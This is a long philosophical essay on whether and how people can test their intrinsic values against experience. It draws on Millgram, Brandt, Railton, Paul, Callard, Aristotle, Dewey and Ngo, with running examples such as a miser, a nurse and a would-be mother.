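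Millgram answers Frankfurt that final ends aren't enough to keep us interested. According to *The Sense of an Ending* (2009), he thinks people can have things to do for their own sake, even very important things, and have no interest in them. We can't choose what interests us, and he thinks boredom's function is to push us towards new ends. He calls this "a kind of intellectual phototropism", after the way plants grow towards light.

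*The Sense of an Ending* objects that this explanation is circular. Boredom is useful for finding new ends only if our old ones stop interesting us, and it would be simpler if they never did. Millgram's remarks about new kinds of work suggest an answer, that old ends can become useless. For example, people who supplied whale blubber for lamps had to find something else to do when the trade disappeared. But this doesn't explain boredom very well, because a blubber merchant could have lost all his customers while the trade still interested him, and plenty of people are bored by jobs that haven't changed.

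The essay tentatively suggests that only things we can finish are interesting. Walking aimlessly may be pleasant, but it isn't interesting. Philosophy is interesting because it contains problems to solve, and once you have solved one you need another. If this is right, a philosopher who gets bored after finishing a book needs a new problem, and her boredom is no reason to think that philosophy isn't worthwhile.

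### Never worth having, or used up?

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boredom*, Arthur Schopenhauer took boredom as proof that existence is worthless, because he thought that if life had any real value, simply being alive would delight us. But good things can bore us too. To use Yao's example, when you have heard an excellent song too many times, you don't conclude that it was never any good.

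The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun makes a similar distinction in *Doing Valuable Time*. According to Knowt's *Notes on Doing Valuable Time*, we can be bored because a thing falls short of what we expected, or because we have exhausted our ways of engaging with it. Williams's example of Elina Makropulos, who has been 42 for three hundred years, is an extreme case of the second kind. Mitchell-Yellin (2021) quotes Williams as saying that she is bored because everything that could happen and make sense to someone like her has already happened. Her ends may still have been good for the first hundred years.

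When the boredom began is often informative. Someone who found sailing boring from the first morning has some reason to think it isn't worthwhile, at least for him. If he loved it for ten years before getting bored, he has more reason to think he has just had too much of it, and he could test this by taking a year off to see whether the pleasure returns. He could also take a friend who has never sailed. If she loves it, that is some evidence that sailing itself hasn't become dull, though it may have become dull for him.

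Boredom can also have causes unrelated to the end. Danckert and Elpidorou (2023), in *In search of boredom*, propose that it signals that our minds are no longer engaged to the right degree. This can happen because what we are doing seems meaningless or because we are struggling to pay attention. A nurse who is bored at the end of a double shift may just be tired, so she should probably sleep before drawing conclusions about nursing. Paying closer attention can help too. Yao imagines a woman who finds the Nevada desert dull until a friend persuades her to look harder, and she notices streaks of colour and wind-carved patterns in the rock. But someone else might notice all of this and still be bored because she prefers cities.

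### Are emotions perceptions of value?

Many philosophers think that emotions in general, not only pleasure and boredom, are ways of perceiving value. Christine Tappolet argues that being afraid of a dog is rather like seeing it as dangerous. This helps explain why someone can remain afraid of a spider he knows is harmless, just as two lines in a well-known illusion still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. Graham Oddie similarly argues that when you want something, it seems good to you.

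Oddie counts more as evidence of value than Millgram does. If Oddie is right, the banker's longing at his desk is already some evidence that being at sea is good. Millgram thinks the banker's best evidence would come from being at sea.

The main difficulty for these theories is that we expect people to have reasons for their emotions. We don't ask people to justify seeing a milk carton, but if a man is afraid of a dog, we can ask him why, and he should be able to mention its teeth or its temper. If he can only say that he feels afraid, we will probably think his fear is unreasonable. So fear seems to need evidence of danger, and it is hard to see how it could also be that evidence.

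Emotions also depend on what people already care about. A father is frightened when his daughter climbs too high because he loves her, so his fear is hardly independent evidence that she matters. Defenders of the theory can reply that perception depends on background too, since you can't recognise a milk carton if you've never seen one. But knowing what a carton looks like doesn't make you more likely to see one that isn't there. If you saw milk because you were hoping for it, your experience would be poor evidence that it was there.

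A miser's delight in running gold coins through his fingers is weak evidence of gold's worth, because he already loved gold and would feel the same delight whether or not it was worth loving. Michelle's thrill at reviving a tree is better evidence. She wanted only to save the cost of a new tree, so she had no love of reviving trees that could have produced the thrill. (She may still have had a taste for such work without knowing it, or the work may have changed her.) Disappointment is good evidence for the same reason when the person hoped to be pleased.

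In Conversations with Tyler's *Elijah Millgram on the Philosophical Life* (2021), Millgram says that people give too much weight to what they think they already know about what matters. The miser plainly does this, since for years his only evidence has come from the one thing he was certain to enjoy. He would learn more from a month of singing in a choir or teaching a neighbour's child to read, if he has never seen the point of either.

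## Would the value survive fuller information?

The philosopher Richard Brandt believed that thinking could be enough to expose a mistaken desire, so the miser could test his love of gold without joining a choir. In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Brandt proposed bringing the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time, to see whether the desire fades. He called this "cognitive psychotherapy". Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that only the facts may influence the result. This rules out the prestige of an adviser, words like "greedy", rewards and punishments, and even relaxation exercises. Brandt calls the miser's love of gold irrational if it would fade under this treatment and rational if it would survive.

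Brandt applied the test to intrinsic desires, the ones Hume thought reason couldn't criticise. He counted a desire as intrinsic if it would persist when the person ignored the desired thing's probable consequences. Brandt thought facts could still change such a desire because we learn desires by association and can unlearn them. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes three ways to unlearn a desire. We can pair what we desire with something unpleasant, stop pairing it with anything pleasant, or remind ourselves how it differs from similar things. Brandt's test relies mostly on reminders, which a person can give herself just by thinking.

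### Four kinds of mistaken desire

Some desires rest on false beliefs. Piper imagines someone who wants to be a stockbroker because she thinks her parents want her to be financially secure, but who then discovers that they care more about her happiness. Other desires and aversions come from advertising or the surrounding culture rather than from experience. For example, a man may dislike the idea of a low-prestige job that he would enjoy. People also generalise from untypical examples, as when one bite from one dog makes someone wary of every dog. Severe deprivation early in life can leave a person driven to accumulate money long after he has enough.

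Suppose the miser grew up poor, and every evening for a year he reminds himself that he is no longer a hungry child and that nobody is going to take his house. Brandt would expect the miser's love of gold to weaken if it came from those early years. Piper doubts that it would. Remembering his poverty might make him proud of his fortune and keener to add to it, or the desire might be too deep in his character to change.

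Brandt replied to doubts of this kind that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection "would actually diminish it". Piper objects that "actually" adds nothing, because "would" still refers to imagined circumstances. But the miser can make the circumstances real by spending the year, and find out whether his desire diminishes.

### What the test shows about ends and means

If the would-be stockbroker loses all interest in the job when she learns what her parents really want, she wanted it only as a means of pleasing them. In general, if you stop wanting something once you learn that it doesn't have the benefits you expected, you wanted it for those benefits. So the test can classify her desire for the job as instrumental, but she wasn't mistaken about an end, since she still wants to please her parents.

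When an agent loses a value after learning more, it matters which fact caused the loss. If the miser gives up gold after learning that a bank would keep his savings safer, he wanted gold for safety. But if he gives it up after realising that he started hoarding because his family was poor, that doesn't show that gold was a means. He has learned where his desire came from, not what gold leads to, and someone who loved gold for its own sake might lose that love after the same discovery.

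A desire may survive the facts and still not be intrinsic. A woman who knows that her neighbour's spaniel is harmless may cross the road to avoid it, though she has nothing against spaniels in themselves. Her fear is left over from an old bite, much as rats were still drawn to a light after they stopped wanting the food that used to come with it. Brandt's insistence on repeating the facts should help, because fifty reminders may remove a fear that one would not. But repetition can't help if she wants something for a benefit she has never thought to question.

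### Good desires that fade and bad ones that last

Sennett mainly objects that some terrible desires would pass the test. An alcoholic may know that he lost his job, his family and his friends through drinking, and still want to drink. Brandt accepted that some desires are so firmly learned at an early age that nothing removes them, and that his definition makes them rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. He suggests that we could instead call a desire rational only if the facts would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if they would have no effect. This seems better, because if the miser still loves gold after a year of reflection, he has learned that the facts don't weaken his love, but not that they support it.

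Sennett also reports an objection by the philosopher Noah Lemos that the test condemns some desires we naturally consider rational. Suppose that before every dinner with friends, a man vividly and accurately pictures what the food will look like in their stomachs. After a month he may not want to go, but it would be odd to conclude that he had been wrong to enjoy those dinners. Brandt can't dismiss the facts about stomachs as irrelevant if a relevant fact is any fact that would change the desire. He could instead define a relevant fact as one that ought to change the desire, but then we would need to know what is worth wanting before we could apply the test.

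Sennett points out that drugs and conditioning can also remove desires. When a drug changes someone's beliefs, we say it has interfered with them, because beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence. He thinks nobody has shown that desires are supposed to respond to facts in the same way. If they aren't, picturing stomachs may just be another way to remove someone's desire to eat, as a drug could.

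### Railton's account

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asks what a better-informed version of you would want for you. He imagines A+, a version of a person A who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited imagination and no faults in his reasoning. Something is good for A if A+ would want to seek it were he in A's actual position. This differs from what A+ wants for himself. For example, A+ has no use for more information, but A may need it badly.

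Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while plenty of clear fluids would soon make him better and even ease his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus, an imagined version of Lonnie who knows all this, would want to drink clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. The fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus would want them, and Lonnie-Plus is only a way of picturing what those facts imply.

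Railton calls something intrinsically good for a person if it is in his interest without reference to any of his other interests. Clear fluids don't meet this condition, since Lonnie needs them in order to get well.

Nobody can ask Lonnie-Plus for advice, but Lonnie can still learn from experience. In Railton's story, he drinks the milk and feels much worse. He then sees a sign for 7-Up, buys a bottle because he wants something familiar, and drinks several more that day. The next morning he feels much better. The next time he is ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up or, failing that, a local lime soda or mineral water. After several such trips, he has come to want clear drinks when he feels this way and to dislike the thought of milk, though he may never find out why clear drinks help.

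Railton calls this process the wants/interests mechanism. He thinks something like it must exist, because creatures that felt no better when their needs were met wouldn't have lasted long. He admits that the mechanism is unreliable, and that it is "entirely possible, and hardly infrequent" for someone to live a normal life without recognising some of his most fundamental interests. People can learn from their culture what others have found out, but a culture can also teach them to want things that are bad for them.

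Lonnie gets feedback from his stomach and his mood, whereas Lonnie-Plus is an ideal. But that feedback was about a means to feeling better. The blog Atheist Ethicist (2016) objects that Lonnie's want for milk combines an end with a belief about how to achieve it, and that only the belief was wrong. He wanted to feel better all along, and the feedback gave him no reason to stop wanting that.

Another of Railton's examples avoids this objection. An undergraduate who thinks he is cut out to be a mathematician takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy, and comes to prefer philosophy, which suits him better. He may well want to do philosophy for its own sake, and he wants it because of how the courses went. It's unclear whether his satisfaction is a good sign that philosophy is in his interest. The argument about creatures that wouldn't have lasted is convincing for water but much less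 so for philosophy. Railton himself says the mechanism becomes less reliable as the link between an interest and a person's satisfaction becomes less direct.

The mechanism is less likely to correct the miser than the undergraduate, because it works by making people dissatisfied. Miser-Plus might want him to sell the gold and see more of his brother. But if the miser is content and has forgotten what it was like to have a brother around, he may never feel that anything is missing.

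### Could anyone be fully informed?

Lonnie-Plus mostly needs to know about dehydration, but an adviser who could tell the miser how to live would have to know what many different lives are like. In 1994 David Sobel argued that nobody could know this and still compare the lives properly. Gwern outlines the argument in *Against utilitarianism*. If the adviser doesn't live the lives himself, he misses what only experience can teach. If he lives them one after another and remembers them, the earlier ones affect the later ones. For example, a man who remembers being a king can't find out what village life is like for someone who has never left the village. If he forgets each life before starting the next, he may reach a different verdict in each.

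Gwern replies that these problems are fatal only if the adviser must never make a mistake, and that no moral theory could meet that standard. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a rough ranking, as people do with flavours of ice cream. According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of Piper's book, Brandt had already admitted that in ordinary choices we can't keep every feature of every option in mind at once, and he advised us to do the best we can.

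Connie Rosati raised a different problem in 1995, which Norlin (1995) illustrates with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating each life takes a different sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that he had no personality of his own from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also suggests that the adviser could be required to know everything the person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know.

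Even if the adviser is possible, we may not care what he wants. Norlin describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults and has no empathy for them. An informed version of her would understand how much this hurts and might want her to stop. But the actual woman may care no more about that than someone who hates chocolate would care about the wishes of an imaginary self who is obsessed with it. Don Loeb generalised this worry. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he argues that full-information accounts try but fail to respect both the idea that your good depends on what you desire and the idea that it depends on how well informed you are.

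In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati that people's ideals about what kind of person to be already help motivate them. If the tactless woman sometimes wishes she were kinder, her informed self is not alien to her. This reply does not cover people who have never had such a wish, and the miser may be one of them.

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks desires make things good should want to correct those desires. We replace the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch made it noon by pointing to twelve, a new battery would be pointless. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information is meant to give people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, but eating it could still be good for her if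 she would love it. Similarly, someone testing which ice cream people like best might have them cleanse their palates between flavours so that they react to the ice cream and not to their toothpaste, and the tester can do this without knowing in advance which flavour should win.

Sobel's reply also suggests what Brandt could say about the dinner guest. Picturing his friends' stomachs doesn't give him a more accurate idea of what the evening will be like, so it shouldn't count. Remembering that the host always starts an argument about politics would count.

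### Becoming a parent

Learning how ice cream tastes doesn't change a person very much, but some experiences change people enough that they may lose the values they would have used to judge the experience. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that having a child is one such experience.

Suppose Ruth, a thirty-four-year-old geologist who loves fieldwork, is deciding whether to have a child. The usual advice is to imagine what having a child would be like and compare that with staying childless. Paul points out that Ruth would need to estimate the value of each outcome, as the brother with the penicillin did, and thinks Ruth can't do this for motherhood. Paul compares people like Ruth to Mary, a scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour, but until she leaves the room she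 doesn't know what it is like to see red, so she can't tell whether she will find it delightful or frightening.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't have known without having it. It is personally transformative if being you feels very different afterwards, for example because you no longer care most about the same things. She thinks having a child is usually both. She concludes that neither having a child nor choosing not to is rational if you base the choice on what you think having a child would be like for you.

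Ruth may know more than Mary, though. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that similar experiences give us partial knowledge of a new one, often enough to estimate how desirable we would find it. Sharadin (2015) also thinks reasonable expectations are enough for a rational decision. Ruth has looked after her nephews, gone without sleep and loved people who needed her, so she might give a probability of 0.7 to finding motherhood worth 8 and 0.3 to finding it worth 2. The expected value is then 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. If she values her present life at 6, she has a slight reason to become a mother, even though she doesn't know exactly how it will feel.

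This helps with what Ruth doesn't know, but not with the change in her preferences. Suppose that as a mother she would rate motherhood at 9 and a life of fieldwork at 4, but after ten more childless years she would rate fieldwork at 8 and motherhood at 4. She will later approve of whichever choice she makes, so she can't use that approval to judge which choice was better.

John Stuart Mill thought that people who know two things well are the best judges of which is better. Ruth the mother has not fully tried both lives, because she has never been childless at forty-four. She also remembers her years of fieldwork from a mother's point of view, which is Sobel's problem about living one life after another.

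### Learning to value something

Ruth could also change her values deliberately. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, calls the work of acquiring a value "aspiration". Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018) quotes her example of someone who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music more. The obvious reason to take the class is the music's value, which the student doesn't yet see. Callard calls the student's reason "proleptic", meaning that the student can partly understand it now but will understand it fully only if the class succeeds.

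Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If your new value follows from your old ones, you haven't really changed, because you have only worked out what you were already committed to. If it doesn't follow from them, you have changed, but the change doesn't seem to be your own doing. Checking your values for coherence doesn't solve this, because you may conclude that you ought to value political activism, given everything else you care about, and still not value it.

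Her solution is that the person you are trying to become sets the standard. Your present desires can lead you to take the class, but your progress depends on how well you come to see what the future music lover will see in music. In the same way, Ruth could spend her Saturdays with her nephews, trying to understand what her sister loves about looking after them. When Ruth is bored, she may suspect she is missing something and look again.

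Ruth can use this to tell whether she is getting closer to valuing what her sister values, but not whether it is worth valuing. A young man who admires misers could spend his Saturdays learning to love gold, and his future self would approve of his progress too. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, also argues that her aspirants respect what they pursue only intellectually and don't desire it. Many real aspirants do desire it. If Ruth starts to enjoy her Saturdays before she has decided anything, she has some evidence that doesn't depend on her future self's approval.

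### Does later satisfaction confirm the new value?

Suppose Ruth says at forty-four that her son is the best thing that ever happened to her. How much this shows depends on how likely she would have been to say it even if motherhood hadn't been worth choosing. Start with a probability of 0.5 that it was worth choosing, by some standard independent of her new preferences. Suppose she would be satisfied with probability 0.95 if it was and 0.85 if it wasn't, because parents usually come to love their children in either case. Her satisfaction then raises the probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 0.53. If she deeply regretted it instead, the probability would fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15) = 0.25. The numbers are invented, but regret would be more informative than satisfaction because she would feel it even though her preferences had changed in favour of motherhood.

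Someone who agrees with Street that value depends on the attitudes of valuers may not accept any such independent standard. On that view, Ruth is probably right to value motherhood now, because it fits everything else she has come to care about. But that doesn't show that she was wrong at thirty-four to care more about rocks. Her satisfaction would reflect her new values without showing that they are better than her old ones.

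She could get better evidence by asking about something narrower than her whole life, such as whether she has come to enjoy looking after children she has no special bond with, or whether she would still want to bring up a child if she were starting again with a different child. Asking whether she regrets having her son will tell her very little, because she loves him and can hardly wish he didn't exist. It would also help if she had written down, before he was born, what she would count as a disappointment. At forty-four she might think some of the items were silly, but she would at least have to explain why.

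## Do ends and means need separate tests at all?

Suppose Ruth's list of possible disappointments includes money trouble, giving up fieldwork and finding small children dull. Money trouble matters to her only because of what it would lead to, while losing fieldwork may matter in itself. But when she judges how motherhood has gone, she will weigh them all together. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought people should test all their values in much this way. If he was right, intrinsic values need no special kind of feedback, because the ordinary kind already applies to them.

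There is a very old argument, however, that people must have some values of a different kind from the rest.

### Must a chain of means end?

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle gave the classic argument that we must want something for its own sake. In *From Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that people make bridles for riding, and that cavalry ride for victory. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, he argues, the series would go on for ever and our desire would be "empty and vain". He thought happiness was the highest thing we want for its own sake, because we choose honour, pleasure and virtue partly for the sake of happiness, but nobody chooses happiness for the sake of them.

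Many commentators accuse Aristotle of a logical mistake. He seems to conclude that there is one end at which every activity aims because every activity aims at some end. That would be like concluding that somebody is everybody's mother because everybody has a mother. *Aristotle on the Best Good* (Vranas, 2005) offers a more charitable reading. Aristotle supposes that there is a supreme end, for which we want everything else, and adds that we want at least one thing for the sake of nothing further. That thing must be the supreme end, since we want everything else for the sake of it.

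An agent can have intrinsic values without having a supreme end. Each chain of reasons only has to stop somewhere, and the nurse's chains might stop in several places.

Nobody can keep infinitely many purposes in mind, so it is hard to believe that a person's chain of purposes could go on for ever. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, argues that Aristotle's claim about empty desire appears false in general but is plausible about ordinary human lives and psychology. *The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1. 1-2* interprets Aristotle as advising people to organise their lives around a final end because they would reason better with one, although they can live without it.

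### Loops and networks

Vranas points out that a finite chain can also have no last link if it forms a loop. A man might work to pay for his car and want the car only to get to work.

The formula for expected future reward shows what is wrong with his situation. Suppose that work and the car are each worth only what the other will bring, and that a thing counts for a tenth less when he has to wait one step for it. Then

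V(work) = 0.9 × V(car) and V(car) = 0.9 × V(work),

so V(work) = 0.81 × V(work), which is true only if V(work) is 0. If he doesn't mind waiting, the equations require only that V(work) equals V(car). Both could be worth a million, or minus a million, and nothing about the loop would settle which. An endless chain has the same problem. Each link could be worth 10 because the next is worth 10, but they could all just as well be worth 0.

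The classicists Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe, whom Vranas quotes, say that someone in a loop could get everything he desires and still gain nothing he "really want[s]". Vranas answers that such a person might also want something in the loop for its own sake, such as driving. This is a good objection to Aristotle, who needed an end that people don't want for the sake of anything else. But people can value a thing both for itself and for its results, as Glaucon said of sight, and Vranas's loop is worth going round because it contains an intrinsic value.

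Values can also support one another in a network. *Intrinsic Value in Nature* quotes the environmental philosophers Routley and Routley, who insisted in 1980 that at least some values must be intrinsic. Anthony Weston instead proposed "interdepending values", and Morito builds on his idea in an ecological approach to protecting the environment.

The nurse's life is a network of this kind. Her job pays for the spare room, the friends who stay there keep her cheerful, and being cheerful makes her better at her job. If she lost one of these, the others would still have some support, which may be why she finds it hard to say what any one of them is for. But if nothing in the network has any reward of its own, the network's expected future reward is 0, however many connections it has. So if her life is worth anything to her, something in it must matter to her for its own sake, though the connections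 make it harder to find out what.

### Can a means be good if nothing is good in itself?

So far the argument has been about what people want. Conee (1980), in *Pleasure and intrinsic goodness*, asks instead whether something can really be good as a means when nothing is intrinsically good. He finds that philosophers have disagreed partly because they meant different things by "instrumental value".

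A vaccine is good as a means if it prevents a dreadful disease, even if the patient never enjoys anything afterwards. Likewise, the Dutch boy who plugged the dike did something valuable just by preventing a flood. So a means can be good without leading to anything intrinsically good, but it must then prevent something bad in itself, such as suffering. Hume's chain of reasons also ends with something to avoid, since its last reason is that a man hates pain.

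Leaving prevention aside, Conee argues that a means can be good only if something is intrinsically good. To add up the value of every good effect in the world, you would have to avoid counting any value twice. If a medicine is good only because it makes a patient better, you have already counted its value once you count her recovery. The same goes for her recovery if it is good only because it lets her go back to work. That leaves only the value things have in themselves. If nothing has any, the total is 0, even if the chain of effects never ends.

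The philosopher Paul Taylor tried to describe a world where things are good only as means to or parts of other things, and so on without end. Its inhabitants would be "practical people" who know how to get things done but have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Conee objects that Taylor shows only that these people call things good. And if they have no such reason, their desires sound as empty as Aristotle said they would be.

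Tanner (2007), in *Intrinsic Value and the Argument from Regress*, concludes more modestly that we can't think about moral value without the idea of intrinsic value. That doesn't show that anything has intrinsic value. Even the stronger conclusion would be little help to the miser. He could infer that if anything is good as a means, something must be good in itself, but he couldn't tell whether that something is gold.

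### Beardsley on good health

In 1965 the philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued that we can know what is instrumentally good without first knowing what is intrinsically good. His example was health. Healthy people get on with their pursuits, whereas ill people run into difficult problems and are less able to solve them. We can observe this without knowing which pursuits are worthwhile in themselves.

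Conee replies that we would have learned only that health helps people get what they seek. Health also helps a burglar work better, so to know that it does more good than harm, we would need evidence that what people do with it is worth doing.

Conee seems right about that, but Beardsley's example still has a practical use. A young woman who has no idea what she wants from life can be fairly sure she should learn to read and look after her health, because both will help with almost anything she might decide on. She can postpone the question of ends for years and still make sensible choices, until she has to choose between two careers that each need all her time.

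Beardsley also made the much stronger claim that nothing has intrinsic value. He thought the concept was useless because we could never know that something had intrinsic value, even if it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that things might have intrinsic value without our knowing it. This is true, but it wouldn't help the miser decide whether to keep his gold. A better answer to Beardsley would be an example of evidence about intrinsic value, such as Michelle's pleasure in reviving the tree, if Millgram is right about what pleasure shows.

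### Dewey's single test

Dewey began with how people respond to things before they think about their values. A baby turns towards a voice, and a child shouts "goody!" at an ice cream. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that he called this valuing. He distinguished it from evaluation, which starts when something goes wrong and a person asks whether she ought to value the thing. Her answer is a value judgement, which Dewey took to be a claim that if she acts in a certain way, certain consequences will follow and she will value them. The encyclopedia sums this up as "try it, you'll like it". She can test the claim by acting on it.

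Suppose a woman who loves ice cream notices that she gets a stomach ache whenever she eats it, and works out that she can't digest lactose, the sugar in milk. She could give up ice cream, take a pill with it, or buy a lactose-free kind. She imagines how each option would go: the pills might have side effects, and the lactose-free ice cream might taste horrible. She decides to try the lactose-free kind, expecting it to taste as good as the ordinary kind without giving her a stomach ache.

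When she eats it, she can be wrong in more than one way. If her stomach still aches, she may have been wrong about the cause. If it tastes like chalk, she was wrong about what she would like. If it is delicious and she feels fine, she has some evidence that her judgement was right. She also has a new desire specifically for lactose-free ice cream, and she understands why she has it.

It isn't clear that she has tested an end, though. Suppose the taste is worth 5 to her, the ache −8 and the nuisance of taking a pill −2. Ordinary ice cream then scores 5 − 8 = −3, giving up ice cream scores 0, ordinary ice cream with a pill scores 5 − 2 = 3, and the lactose-free kind scores 5. These numbers fully account for her choice, and she never had a reason to change the 5 or the −8. She is like the brother who learned that his sister was allergic to penicillin.

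### What the cost of the means can teach

Dewey would object to writing down the numbers in advance, because he thought we don't fully know what our end is until we know how we will reach it.

In one example, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would reach across is narrow at one end, and she has bad balance. Then she notices a hungry-looking bear on the other side and decides she doesn't want to go to the lake after all. Dewey thought it would be irrational to treat the lake as a fixed end and think only about how to get there.

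That is good advice, but she would presumably still go if there were a bridge and no bear. She has learned that the lake is hard and dangerous to reach, which doesn't make being there worth less in itself. Dewey didn't separate the difficulty of getting a thing from its worth so sharply, because he thought of valuing a thing mainly as tending to pursue it. On that view, someone who stops pursuing a thing because it is too hard or dangerous to get does value it less.

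A man buying a suit is a better example for Dewey. He has always cared more about price and durability than about style, but now he needs a suit to interview for a much better-paid job. His old priorities fit his old life, so they don't settle how much style should matter to him now. A stylish suit might help him get the job, and he expects to care more about style once he can afford it. Dewey thought the man has to decide how much weight to give each quality while he looks at the actual suits, and that he may leave the shop caring more about style than when he entered.

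Unlike the brother, whose utilities are fixed, the man revises his preferences as he chooses. He may even come to like a well-cut jacket for its own sake after first considering it only as a means to a job. But he might just have acquired a taste for good tailoring, without finding out that it was worth having.

Dewey also had to explain why some attitudes seem bad whatever they lead to. A man who laughs at news of a distant earthquake does the victims no further harm. Dewey thought we condemn this kind of pleasure mainly because it tends to make people cruel, and each indulgence strengthens that tendency. He could accept that a kind person hates such laughter without first thinking about its results. But if the man laughs on his deathbed, he will never have another chance to be cruel. Dewey could still say that we are right to hate a trait that usually does harm, but many people would say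 that the laugh itself was bad.

### Judging consequences by other values

The main objection to Dewey is that all his tests end with somebody liking or disliking the result. The woman rejects ordinary ice cream because she dislikes stomach aches. If she has to test that dislike by its consequences too, she will need some other like or dislike to judge those consequences. It seems she must either keep testing forever or take something to be good or bad without a test, which is Aristotle's argument again.

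Dewey agreed that "judgment at some point runs against the brute act of holding something dear". But he thought that a person can question on one occasion what she takes for granted on another. The woman who now uses her dislike of pain to judge ice cream may want to run a marathon next year, and then she can ask whether that dislike has kept her from doing too many things. Every valuing is therefore provisional, even though a person can't question all of her valuings at once.

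Similarly, you can check the kitchen clock against your watch, and your watch against the station clock, even though any of them could be wrong. But if you set every clock in the house by the kitchen clock, you learn nothing when they agree. In the same way, if the miser judges his health, his friends and his free time by how much gold they bring him, he learns nothing by testing his love of gold against them.

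Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*, thinks Dewey never made clear how a person's immediate liking is related to the value she arrives at by testing. Dewey wrote that desiring something only raises the question of whether it is desirable. But when the woman tastes the lactose-free ice cream and likes it, her response is also just a liking. If that liking settles the question, Dewey's theory seems to rest on immediate liking. If it doesn't, he needs to say what more she has found out.

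In a late footnote, Dewey admitted that he had drawn too sharp a distinction between the two, and said that they were phases of one process. Eames tries to complete his answer by pointing out that the same person feels and thinks, and that she can learn about the causes and effects of her feelings. This seems to describe the woman reasonably well, since she likes her new ice cream knowing what is in it and how she will feel afterwards. She has better grounds for confidence than before. But if somebody doubts that the taste is worth enjoying, what she knows about the ice cream can't show her that it is.

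### Making ends fit together

In *Truth and Ends in Dewey's Pragmatism*, Richardson (1998) thinks Dewey struggled for most of his career over what role to give final ends and never found a satisfactory answer. Richardson himself thinks people can reason about final ends, and in his 1994 book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* he argued for revising them so that they cohere. He thinks a final end can guide and limit what a person does without being something to get as much of as possible.

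For example, the nurse may value both honesty and being a good sister for their own sake. Then her sister gets engaged to a man the nurse can't stand, and asks what she thinks of him. If being a good sister means always being encouraging, the nurse can't be both honest and a good sister. She might decide that a good sister says an unwelcome thing once, kindly, and then helps with the wedding. In that case, her sister's question has brought two of her ends into conflict and led her to change her idea of what a good sister is, rather than to find a better means of being one.

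This lets events count against an end that predicts nothing. But this only works when a person's ends conflict, and the miser's don't if he measures the value of everything in gold. Even when a person's ends fit together, it's unclear how much that shows. When two witnesses tell the same story, we take their agreement seriously because we think each might well have been right on her own and they didn't prepare the story together. A person's ends have developed together, and she has adjusted them to fit, so their agreement is weaker evidence that any of them is worth having.

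### Ngo's analogy with genes

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals is confused. We could try to sort genes in the same way. Instrumental genes would help an organism reproduce, and terminal genes would be the ones it reproduces in order to pass on. In plants, you might pick the genes for chlorophyll, which hardly ever change, as the terminal ones. You could then correctly predict that other genes will evolve in whatever ways help to pass on the chlorophyll genes.

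There are no terminal genes. Some genes evolved early, and many later ones came to depend on them. Evolution could replace the early genes in principle, but it rarely finds a way to do so without breaking what depends on them. Ngo thinks human values develop similarly. We begin with a few values, find strategies for achieving them, and become attached to those strategies, which then give rise to strategies of their own. In his view, we can describe which goals have power over which others, and which are easiest to replace, without calling any of them terminal.

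This explains why some values resist revision. A man who has built his marriage, friendships and career around his religion would have to rethink all of them if he gave it up. But something can be hard to replace without being valued for its own sake. A country that drives on the left would have to change its road signs, junctions and buses to switch, yet hardly anyone there values driving on the left for its own sake. Conversely, someone may enjoy ten minutes of sunshine for its own sake even though nothing else in her life depends on it.

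The analogy also fails in one respect. There are no terminal genes because evolution doesn't value anything, but people do value things. One of Ngo's readers contrasted spinach with chocolate. Someone who eats spinach only because he thinks it is healthy will stop if he learns that it isn't, but he can want chocolate without believing it is healthy. This difference remains even if his taste for chocolate developed late and would be easy to change.

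Ngo thinks people can't adopt a new goal without giving it some importance of its own, just as a company can't hire people without letting them influence its culture. Means can become ends, as Mill thought happens with money. But another reader pointed out that people do many jobs without ever learning to love them, and love many things the first time they try them.

So Ngo has given an agent a reason to be careful about what it infers when a value has survived every attempt to change it. The value may have survived only because too much else depends on it.

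### Greenberg and a critic

A critic of Greenberg's advice about intrinsic values described values as rewards that people assign to themselves to train their own planning. Closer to the idea of a network, the critic also argued that we can't tell intrinsic values from instrumental ones because intrinsic values are instrumental to each other. Greenberg replied that he and the critic meant different things by "intrinsic value."

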